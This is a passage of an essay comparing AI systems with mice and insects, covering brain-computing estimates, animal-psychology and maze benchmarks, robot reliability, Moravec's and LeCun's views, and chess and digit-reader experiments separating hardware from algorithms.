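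If a mouse's brain were as inefficient as the bee's seems to be, a program might match a mouse with a thousandth of the middle estimate, or 10^9 FLOP/s. A desktop processor could do ten times that in 2002. With the critic's factor of 20, the program would need 5×10^10 FLOP/s. But we can't infer much from either factor about a machine that has to do everything a mouse does, because each factor comes from a program that does one thing.

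### Tests from animal psychology

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a broader set of tests in a simulated laboratory called Animal-AI. A ball-shaped agent moves around a walled arena, collecting green and yellow spheres that stand for food and avoiding red areas that end the test. Researchers can rebuild experiments from animal psychology by adding ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and blocks that the agent can push. In a detour test, the food is visible behind a barrier, and the agent has to move away from the food to get around the barrier. In other tests, researchers hide the food to see whether the agent still looks for it, or put it where the agent can reach it only by using a tool.

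The full set has 900 tasks in ten levels. In a 2019 competition, more than 60 teams trained agents without seeing the tasks in advance. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best agents did much worse than a human child at everything except fetching food, comparing quantities, and what the organisers called internal modelling. Fetching food is fairly easy for reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), two standard versions of reinforcement learning learned a foraging task in a million steps and did about as well as a program with hand-written rules.

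Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave 40 of the tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. They solved some of the easiest tasks and few of the harder ones. They never did better than the ten best competition agents. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had played the same tasks and did better than both the models and the agents.

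The models had some handicaps that the children did not. They saw only one picture after each script, so a model that turned around in one script could miss food to its side. They could send at most 30 scripts per task, and they started each task with no memory of the previous ones. The models are also more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Newer language models have done much better on rodent tests converted to text. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) rebuilt nine laboratory tests as small maps made of typed characters. They include the Morris water maze, in which a mouse swims until it finds a hidden platform, and a box in which pressing the right lever brings food. Bugaud instructed each model to maximise its reward and test hypotheses, but did not state the goal, which the model had to discover from the rewards over repeated trials.

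| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement learner | 31.2% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 68.0% |
| Rodents, approximate | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |

The largest improvement was in a maze with eight arms, four of which contain food. To do well, an animal has to remember which arms it has already visited. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time. The best of the smaller, downloadable models scored 10%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%.

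No rodent did the versions of the tests that Claude Opus 4.7 did, so we can't conclude that it beat rodents at their own tests. Bugaud derived the rodent figure from learning curves published by other laboratories, which used different rules and ways of scoring. Each model's score is also its best result from three ways of drawing the map. One of these showed the whole maze from above, with the water maze's hidden platform marked by a symbol, and a simple route-finding program that reads this map reaches the platform every time. Small changes to the set-up, such as how many moves the model made at once, raised one model's score from 20% to 57%. Language models were presumably also trained on many descriptions of these famous experiments.

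The test does show that a language model can work out an unstated goal from rewards and keep track of where it has been. Computing power alone does not explain the scores, since the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Running the smaller model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. At 70 tokens a second, that is about 10^12 FLOP/s, the same as the middle estimate for a mouse brain. So a language model with roughly a mouse's computing power did fairly well on simplified rodent tests that did not require it to see, smell or walk.

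### Finding a target in fog

The 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition is a closer match, because real mice and machines did the same task in the same virtual world. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) held each mouse's head still in front of three screens while it ran on a floating foam ball. Running moved the mouse through a virtual landscape of trees, grass and shifting shadows. A grey object appeared up to 30 degrees to the left or right, and the mouse got a drop of water if it reached the object within five seconds. Mice took about 13 sessions to become experts, defined as succeeding in at least 70% of trials at the full distance.

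The competing programs received the same landscape as a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels and controlled the same three movements: forward and back, sideways, and turning. Teams could train them in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested them in both and under three other visual disturbances that they had kept secret. The score was the average of the mean success rate and the success rate in the worst condition.

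Schneider and colleagues expected the disturbances to expose a weakness in the machines. Their own example programs often failed, whereas the competition's website, Mouse vs. AI, reports only a modest drop in success for mice that had trained only in clear conditions. But the disturbances also barely reduced the winning program's success. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.8% on average and 94% in the worst condition. That is probably at least as good as the mice, although 70% was only the minimum for an expert and some mice may have scored far higher. Mice can also fail because they lose interest. Sessions ended after about 20 minutes, when the animals had drunk enough and stopped trying.

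The winning network had only 1.4 million parameters and two layers for processing the picture. It needs about 7 million FLOP per picture, counting the multiplications and additions in its layers. At 45 pictures a second, the rate on the mice's screens, it would need about 3×10^8 FLOP/s, roughly a three-thousandth of the middle estimate for a mouse brain. A 24-layer network scored only 66% because it did well in training but poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

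The network trained for 1.75 million steps, which is about 11 hours of experience if each step lasted as long as one picture on the mice's screens, or about two days at ten steps a second. A mouse reached expert level after about four hours of running, so it was more sample-efficient, but not enormously so. But the mouse had a harder job, because it first had to learn that the grey object mattered and how to steer with the ball.

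A second part of the competition measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. Pham and colleagues won that too, but with a different network, which had 16 layers and 17.8 million parameters. Deep networks were better models of the brain, even though simple ones did better at the task. This supports estimating the computing power needed to behave like a mouse separately from the power needed to copy a mouse's brain.

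### Learning a maze

The best evidence of how quickly mice learn comes from a labyrinth. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, then left the animal alone for the night. One dead end had a water spout, which the mice had to find without training or guidance. After giving a drop, the spout stopped working for 90 seconds.

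All ten thirsty mice found the spout within 2,000 seconds. After about ten rewards on average, they could run to it efficiently from the entrance. The route has six junctions with three options at each, so choosing at random would give the right sequence once in 729 attempts. The mice had therefore learned 6 × log2(3) = 9.5 bits of information. About half of them also improved suddenly during the night, when they began to take long direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze. On their first deep trip into the maze, before they could have known its layout, nearly all the mice returned to the exit without a wrong turn, mostly by a different route from the one they took in.

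Mice can also learn very slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues contrasted the labyrinth with a common laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small wheel to report whether a light is on its left or right. The rule contains one bit, yet mice need about 10,000 trials over several weeks to get two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfection. Such tasks are easy for machines. In Bugaud's tests, the simple reinforcement learner, which never solved a spatial maze, scored 98% over 50 trials in the lever-pressing box. So mice learn quickly when the task resembles what they normally do, but they do not learn everything quickly.

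In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual version of the labyrinth for people and programs. People who could see only a step or so ahead collected about 16 rewards in an hour, compared with about 19 for mice in the original. The programs included a DQN, which is a standard kind of reinforcement learner, and the language model o1-mini. Neither collected any rewards when it was told only what was immediately around it. This is not surprising for the DQN, because if it reacts only to its current view, it can't tell one junction from another in a maze where they all look the same.

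Guimarães and colleagues then gave the programs their exact position and direction, which a mouse has to keep track of for itself. The DQN now learned the best route, but it needed 100,000 steps. A mouse, which makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, learned the route within about the first hour. One decision at a junction covers several of the program's steps, but the mouse still clearly needed less experience. o1-mini collected a few rewards in 600 steps, by which point the record of its moves was too long for it to read. Its run took seven hours and cost $15.

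The 100,000 steps took one minute on a single GPU. A program that needs many steps to learn can therefore make up for it by taking them quickly, provided someone has built a simulation for it to practise in. Guimarães and colleagues also pointed out that Dyna, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, could easily solve this maze by exploiting the maze's regular grid. The DQN's result shows how inefficient one basic method is and does not set a limit for machines in general.

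Mice may be using something like Dyna's approach. In September 2026, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues reported in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* that mice learned a complex route through a new three-dimensional labyrinth within a few rewards. Their computer models suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice explored and built a model of the maze.

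More surprisingly, mutant mice that lacked both the neocortex and the hippocampus, the regions that textbooks associate with this kind of learning, could do all of it too. They learned later, mainly because they explored less efficiently, but they remembered the task for weeks. This makes it harder to say how much of a mouse's processing a task requires. If the cerebellum, which holds most of a mouse's neurons, were also unnecessary, fewer than 10 million neurons would be enough to learn a labyrinth quickly, and estimating the task's difficulty from the whole brain's FLOP/s would overstate it about sevenfold.

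### A simulated rat

All these tests make movement easy for the machine. A mouse in a labyrinth has to coordinate its legs, spine and tail to turn a corner, while the DQN just selects "turn". Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues tried to include this coordination in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (June 2024, corrected 2025). They trained a neural network to move a realistic rat body in a physics simulator.

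The researchers first recorded real rats moving freely and reconstructed their postures in three dimensions. They then gave the network the current state of the simulated body and the next few postures from a recording, and the network had to produce the forces that would make the body follow them. They trained it by reinforcement learning, giving more reward the more closely the body matched the recording. After training, the network could reproduce a wide range of natural behaviour, including walking, rearing and grooming.

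Its internal activity also predicted the activity of neurons in two movement areas of real rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' own movements did. The correction dealt with a software bug that had caused the researchers to discard good recordings. The number of neurons rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in one area and from 843 to 1,177 in the other, and the conclusions stayed the same.

A real rat had already decided when to walk, where to look and when to stop and groom, so the network had to learn only how to carry out those decisions. It never had to find food or notice danger. Many people consider this control of movement the hardest part of building an artificial animal, but the network achieved it only in simulation. Unlike a robot outside the laboratory, it could fall without damage and practise for as long as its owners would pay for computing.

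### Evolved knowledge and rehearsed tasks

Comparisons of learning speed favour animals because a mouse starts with knowledge that its ancestors acquired through evolution. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters. They had eight mice cross an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them and blew a puff of air at any mouse it caught. A reinforcement learner performed the same task in a simulated copy of the arena.

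The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the program about 80%, but they behaved quite differently. The mice waited near the entrance, kept close to the walls and visited 77% of the arena. The program took direct routes that often passed close to the robot and visited only 21% of the arena. The mice avoided the robot after a single puff, whereas the program usually needed several.

The program earned one point for reaching the water and lost one for each puff of air, so taking risks to save time made sense. Mice inherit caution from ancestors that faced deadly predators, and they stay cautious even when the worst that can happen is a puff of air. To make the program more mouse-like, Han and colleagues multiplied the weight of bad experiences by 200 and penalised actions with uncertain results, in effect adding some of that caution by hand. The overlap between the places the program visited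 and the places the mice visited rose from 21% to 86%.

Inherited knowledge probably helps in mazes too. Rosenberg and colleagues found that all 19 of their mice followed almost the same rules at junctions, such as preferring to alternate left and right turns, with probabilities that varied by only about 3% between animals. Mice live in tunnels, so these rules may be inherited. A program that follows them explores the labyrinth much more efficiently than one that turns at random. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice in a new arena had to learn where the paths went but innately preferred a short path to shelter over a long one.

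Comparisons of final scores have the opposite bias, because machines usually train on the task they are tested on. Pham's network was trained only to run towards grey objects in one virtual landscape. Changing the weather was a fair test of its vision, but the network would fail in Rosenberg's labyrinth. The mice could presumably have learned either task without forgetting how to groom, nest and hide. Animal-AI avoided this problem by keeping its tasks secret, and the machines did worst there. Bugaud's models had no special training for his tests either, and the best of them did well, so machines may be getting better at unfamiliar tasks, at least those that people can put into text.

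Comparing the animals' ten rewards with the machine's 100,000 steps is an unfair test of learning methods, because the animals had a head start and the machine began with no knowledge. But mouse-level AI has to cope in unfamiliar places, such as a barn that nobody has simulated. It can't practise there 100,000 times, so it must already have the knowledge it needs when it arrives. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether that knowledge comes from evolution, training or a programmer.

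Computing speed does not seem to be the obstacle for single skills. The GTX 980 graphics card of 2014 had enough memory for about 700 networks the size of Pham's, and enough speed to run them all at once. Nobody knows how to train 700 networks that would together match a mouse's abilities, or how such a machine would choose which network should control its behavior when it is hungry, has young in the nest and smells a cat.

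## What robots and language models in use show

Robots that people buy have to combine several skills and use them in places their makers never saw. Few laboratory tests require this. Moravec's forecasts were about such robots, and enough of his dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Moravec's forecasts

In 1999 Moravec expected the first "universal robots" by 2010. These human-sized machines would have lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS and do almost any simple chore that somebody had programmed, such as fetching things, mowing a lawn or picking up clutter. Mouse-like robots with 100,000 MIPS would follow, and they would also learn from experience, for example by repeating a way of grasping a handle that had worked quickly and avoiding one that had broken something. By 2003 he had postponed the lizard-like robots to 2020 and doubled their computing power, and he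 expected mouse-like robots, with 300,000 MIPS, within about 30 years.

The computing power that Moravec thought his robots would need arrived early. In 2010 Intel launched a $999 desktop processor that ran at about 150,000 MIPS on a standard benchmark, thirty times what he had thought a lizard-like robot needed and more than his 1999 figure for a mouse-like one. A $499 processor from 2017 reached 300,000 MIPS. But people could not buy a robot capable of almost any simple chore in either 2010 or 2020, so his predictions of a lizard-like robot were wrong both times. His deadline for a mouse-like robot is about 2033.

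Moravec was much more accurate about robots finding their way around. He predicted vacuum cleaners that would learn the layout of a home, clean while people were out and return to a dock to recharge. In 2003 he thought the parts would be cheap enough for consumers within ten years. The Roomba then had no map and crossed rooms largely by bumping into things, but by 2010 a company called Neato was selling a $399 cleaner that mapped rooms with a laser. Seegrid, which Moravec co-founded in 2003, went on to sell self-driving warehouse trucks. His forecasts failed where a robot would have to handle many kinds of object. He expected vacuum cleaners to lead to robots with arms that tidied and dusted, but the first widely sold cleaner with an arm, which can pick up a sock, came out only in 2025.

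### How well robots work in 2026

In Moravec's experience, customers rejected commercial robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or wandered off. He wrote that a robot earned "the equivalent of a sick day" after six months without trouble.

Driverless cars have probably come closest to that standard in a complicated setting. Waymo's taxis carry passengers through several American cities without a driver, and by the company's own analyses they injure people much less often than human drivers. They depend on detailed maps, and their software can request advice from a remote employee in unclear situations. Computing power has not been enough on its own. Tesla's 2019 car computer did 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than the highest plausible estimate for a mouse brain, but for years afterwards the company required drivers to watch the road.

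Drones can do a narrow job well with a small computer. In 2023 a University of Zurich drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its onboard computer does about 7×10^11 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's best guess for a mouse brain. But Swift had practised that course in simulation, and its builders had not trained it to recover from a crash.

Humanoid robots have improved quickly at movement. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than any human has. The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the author that people judge robots badly because acrobatics impress them, though a simple task like picking up a Coke can may be much harder for a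 machine.

The best numbers for robots in unfamiliar places come from the manufacturer Figure. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that in September 2026 Figure's humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained the same way but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

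That is a big improvement, but 56% is still very unreliable. A robot with that success rate would complete ten jobs in a row about 0.3% of the time. A robot that did ten jobs a day and failed once in six months would have a success rate of 99.94%. The comparison is a little harsh, because Moravec's customers were complaining about robots that got lost or stuck, which is worse than folding a towel badly.

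Robots do better at repeating one job. An earlier Figure model spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding, with safety barriers around it. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Robots in general seem to have difficulty with new tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data. A Physical Intelligence model is a partial exception, as it nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which nobody had trained it to do.

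These robots have at least a mouse's computing power. In August 2025 Nvidia launched Jetson Thor, a $3,499 computer for humanoid robots. It has 128 gigabytes of memory and does up to 2×10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The memory could hold a mouse's synapses if their true number is near the low end of the estimates. A robot can also send its camera images to a data centre with far more computing power than it could carry, but this has not produced a robot that copes in every environment.

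### Insects as a lower bar

Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision and robotics, argues that machines have not even caught up with insects. In *Singularity missed* he noted that on Kurzweil's chart, $1,000 would buy an insect's capability in 2001. A bee can fly miles through unfamiliar places, find a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and return home without GPS. A military drone with an insect's abilities could carry a grenade for miles, find an enemy target, drop the grenade on it and return. Armies would have good reason to use such a drone, but in 2024 the ones in Ukraine were flying by remote control.

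Kurzweil's date was about right for the hardware, since a desktop processor in 2002 had nearly the estimated computing power of a honeybee's brain. If Piekniewski is right about the behaviour, insect-level AI is a clearer failure than mouse-level AI, because researchers have had longer to build it and an insect's brain is much smaller.

But remote control of military drones doesn't prove that autonomous ones are impossible, because armies have legal and practical reasons to want a person to choose the target. Since the 1990s Israel has had the Harpy, which flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the transmitter without an operator. Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves for the last few hundred metres once a person has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. Piekniewski's case would be stronger if he had compared the bee with civilian robots,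 because no machine lands on swaying flowers hundreds of times a day, for weeks, and finds its own fuel.

Marshall and Barron (2024) drew a different lesson from bees in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, arguing that robots need better-designed software rather than more computing. By their estimate, a bee has fewer than half a billion synapses, yet it can fly without practice and needs only about twenty minutes of flights around the hive before it navigates well. The language models they compared it with have 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. These models are transformers, networks made of the same block of layers repeated many times. Before training, a transformer has no parts specialised for seeing, smelling or navigating, so it has to learn nearly everything from data.

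An insect's brain, by contrast, comes with specialised parts. One region processes the pattern of polarised light around the sun and passes the result to a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the insect is facing. Another region uses that heading to work out where objects are. Each part exploits regularities in its own kind of input, so it needs little computation and the insect has little to learn. Marshall and Barron want engineers to copy these circuits. Marshall also works for Opteran Technologies, which does this commercially.

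The bee shows that an animal can act autonomously with very little computing hardware, so if robots still can't match it, the reason is not a lack of computing speed. But a design that needs little computation to run may still be hard to find. Marshall and Barron acknowledge that evolution "pre-trained" animal brains for 600 million years, and nobody has yet reverse-engineered enough of a bee to build a machine that does everything it does. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% came from more data, the approach Marshall and Barron doubted.

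The best reply to both arguments is that machines can already do many things no insect can, such as driving a taxi or folding a towel, and that software is not the only thing holding robots back. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while the tiny sensors that companies have fitted into robot fingertips don't survive heavy use. Cost has also been a problem. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s and whose modern equivalent costs about $50,000. It says the best robot hands are now as dexterous as human ones, although getting a robot to do a job once is much easier than getting it to do so hundreds of times a day for years. There is also little demand for an artificial bee or mouse, so nobody has spent as much on one as companies have spent on driverless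 cars.

Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its body or its program. If a person can do a job through the robot's cameras and hands but the robot's own program can't, the program is the limit. In 2024 Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party, apparently with people controlling them remotely. As Understanding AI put it, the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software wasn't. Poor hands may well be what keeps robots from threading a needle, but they don't explain why a robot that can serve drinks under human control can't do so alone.

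### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals that saw or moved badly starved or were eaten, so these skills have been improving for hundreds of millions of years, and seeing feels easy only because so much of the brain is devoted to it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it.

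On this explanation, perception needs much more computing than reasoning, so robots should catch up with animals as computers get faster. This has partly happened, as machines are now good at recognising objects and walking over rough ground, which seemed hopeless in 1988. But Moravec also expected human-like reasoning to come last. He predicted that robots would first get a lizard's abilities, then a mouse's and a monkey's, and that only the fourth generation, around 2040, would be able to abstract and generalise. He thought programs that manipulate symbols would need a robot's model of the physical world to give those symbols meaning.

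Language models climbed Moravec's ladder in a different order, reaching the top in mathematics while robots were still failing to make beds. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that he produced it with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and that two independent groups confirmed it. Mathematicians have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems with AI since September.

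The paradox may therefore have as much to do with data as with evolution. People have written down much of their reasoning, and language models can learn from it. Nobody has a comparable record of what picking up a can feels like, including the force on each finger. The evolutionary explanation isn't wrong, but by itself it doesn't predict that a machine without a body would prove the Riemann hypothesis before one with a body could reliably tidy a room.

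### LeCun on cats and children

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has been the best-known critic of the idea that language models are leading to general intelligence. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI was nowhere near the level of cats and dogs, which it would have to reach before the human level. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying, "We can’t even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence."

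LeCun was still as critical in 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that systems that handle language well are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that current AI does not come close to animals, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning.

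LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, a program that predicts what state the world will be in after a particular action. An animal with such a model can try out actions in its head and choose the one that leads where it wants to go, even in a situation it has never met. The way language models are trained, by predicting the next word, is hard to adapt to this because a model can give every possible word a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. LeCun therefore wants programs that predict an abstract summary of what will happen and ignore details such as how each leaf will move. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build them, so he has a financial interest in the argument as well.

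His latest version of it is about data. In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT Home reported on 30 November 2026, he said that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 100 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerves:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

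So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the model got from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

By the same calculation, a mouse's optic nerve should carry about 0.1 megabytes a second, because it has about 50,000 fibres, compared with about a million in a person's. Mice open their eyes at about two weeks old, so a mouse that is awake half the time has seen for 1.8 million seconds by eight weeks and received about 180 gigabytes. That is less than a five-hundredth of the language model's text. Whiskers and smell would add to it, but probably not enough to make up the difference. A mouse's advantage must therefore come from the kind of data it receives, from what it inherited or from how it learns, rather than from having had more data.

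LeCun's critics can point to what language models have done since 2023. Proving the Riemann hypothesis took long chains of reasoning, so it is hard to argue that language models can't plan at all, although LeCun would answer that planning a proof is different from planning a jump. Language models are also more capable with physical things than he said in April. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, which was not designed to control robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when somebody connected it to a robot arm and a camera. However, the picture stays still while the model thinks, which makes painting easier than jumping onto a moving branch, as a cat can.

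LeCun seems to be right that no machine understands its surroundings the way an animal does. He was probably wrong to treat this understanding as a prerequisite for AI's other abilities, since machines without it have done research mathematics.

### A language model on a $1,000 computer

The largest models achieved these results, but a small one shows what cheap hardware can do. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, released in August 2025, has 4 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anybody. At four bits each, the parameters take up 2 gigabytes, so they fit easily in the 8 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5050, a graphics card that a complete $1,000 computer could include in late 2026.

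Alibaba reported that the model correctly answered 81% of the questions in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Students who qualify for this exam by doing well in an earlier competition typically get about a third right. The model can also explain a legal letter, write short programs and translate between dozens of languages. It is more than a year old, so such a computer can now do at least this much. The same card could run a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model from Bugaud's rodent tests.

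The card can read 320 gigabytes a second from its memory and must read the 2 gigabytes of parameters once for each token, so it can produce at most 160 tokens a second. That works out to 1.3×10^12 FLOP/s, close to the middle estimate for a mouse brain. A cheap computer doing about as much arithmetic as a mouse brain can therefore beat most teenagers at competition mathematics, but it still can't navigate a simple physical space.

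Parameters are less directly comparable with synapses than the numbers suggest.

| | Parameters or synapses |
|---|---|
| Winning network in the mouse fog task | 1.4 million |
| Honeybee (Marshall and Barron) | Under 500 million |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion |
| Mouse | 70 to 700 billion |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion |

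If a parameter were equivalent to a synapse, GPT-3 would have matched a mouse in 2020. Parameters and synapses do store similar amounts of information. Neuroscientists estimate that a synapse's strength holds about five bits, and engineers can often compress a parameter to four bits with little loss. But a brain also stores information in the pattern of connections between its neurons, whereas most artificial networks connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

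One parameter can also do the job of many synapses, because an image network reuses the same few parameters across a whole picture, while an animal needs separate synapses for each part of its field of view. But a mouse's synapses change as it explores, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can store notes on a conversation, but this doesn't make it permanently better at a task.

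A small network with a lot of training can also do better than a large one with little. A parameter count measures how much a network could store, not whether it has learned anything useful. IBM's simulated rodent cortex, for example, had as many synapses as a mouse might, but they were wired at random.

### What "comparable to a mouse" can mean

Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts place each animal at a single height, so a computer is either above the mouse or below it. A single scale works for operations per second but not for ability, because Claude is far better than any mouse at mathematics and Figure's robot is worse than one at getting around a cluttered room. Comparisons on a single task are still meaningful. For example, Swift flies through gates better than a mouse would, and a mouse learns a labyrinth from fewer rewards than a standard learning program does. But averaging such results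 into one level would require deciding how much each ability counts, such as proving theorems relative to building nests.

A machine can still be comparable to a mouse in range. It would have to be adequate at all of a mouse's skills at once, without anybody choosing the skill for it, though it wouldn't need to beat the mouse at each one. A test would be to leave a robot in an unfamiliar barn for six months, Moravec's own standard of reliability, with no map and no remote helper. The robot would have to find power as a mouse finds food, remember where the good places were, get out of the way of animals, and learn to avoid whatever had damaged it. A wild mouse does this for most of its life, which is often not much longer than six months.

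No robot of 2026 would be likely to last a week. What robots lack is probably not the kind of intelligence that exams measure. Large language models might help a lot with slower decisions, such as where to look for a socket or whether to move before winter, and Astra's painting suggests they could do so sooner than LeCun expects. They would help less with escaping a cat, because a mouse has a fraction of a second to react and a large model can take longer than that to produce its first word.

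## Experiments that separate computing power from data and algorithms

We cannot tell what today's robots lack from their failures alone. Faster computers, larger datasets and better methods usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell from a finished machine which of them made the difference. Some researchers have therefore held one fixed and varied another, mostly for chess, images and language. They found that better software can replace a great deal of computing power, but that some of the best software outperforms the alternatives only when it has plenty of computing power.

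### A modern chess program at 1990s speed

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the blogger hippke, tested whether a better program could have done it on a desktop computer. Hardware overhang means that computers are fast enough for a task before anybody has a good enough program. The blogger took Stockfish 8, a leading program that did not use neural networks, and limited how many positions it could examine to imitate a slower computer. The blogger then used ten thousand games against slower copies of Stockfish and older programs to give each version a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

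Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994. On Moravec's chart, that is less computing power than a housefly has.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the test using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of general benchmarks. This moved the date when a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The best programs that people ran on ordinary computers did not play that well until about 2006, roughly nine years after the hardware was fast enough.

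| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 546,000 | 3097 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Better programming can only partly make up for a slow computer. Cutting the number of positions Stockfish searched by a factor of 32 lowered its rating by 205 points at the top of the table and by 1,074 at the bottom.

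In a comment on the first post, hippke acknowledged giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. This probably made little difference, since the amount of memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Chess programs have also played very well on actual slow hardware. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a 528-megahertz phone, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*.

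Stockfish's developers test changes by having different versions play thousands of quick games, which takes fast computers. A 1997 desktop could have run Stockfish, but programmers who had only such desktops might have taken far longer to develop it.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the same blogger found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became only eight times faster. Giving the old program eight times the computing closed 30 to 50% of the gap in ratings, so better algorithms accounted for the other 50 to 70%. The games lasted half a minute or less, and the split might differ in longer ones.

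*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, reports a similar result for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Over two decades, better algorithms helped these programs at least as much as better hardware did.

If mouse-level AI had followed chess, it would have arrived in 2023, nine years after the 2014 crossing. The actual delay is longer, but the difference means little because the date of the crossing is uncertain by several years and chess is a much easier target. Chess programmers had exact rules and could tell from the result of each game whether a change had helped.

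### A digit reader from 1989

A network that learns can have unused potential, as can a program like Stockfish 8, whose rules people wrote by hand. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. Training on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 5.0% of 2,007 new digits.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection, and his copy of the network misread 4.1%. He then added methods researchers had invented or popularised since 1989, each on top of the previous ones. Finally, he trained the network on more images.

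| Version of the network | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| With a measure of error designed for choosing between categories | 4.38% |
| With a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters | 3.59% |
| With training images randomly shifted by a pixel, and more training | 2.19% |
| With simpler units, some switched off at random during training, and more training | 1.59% |
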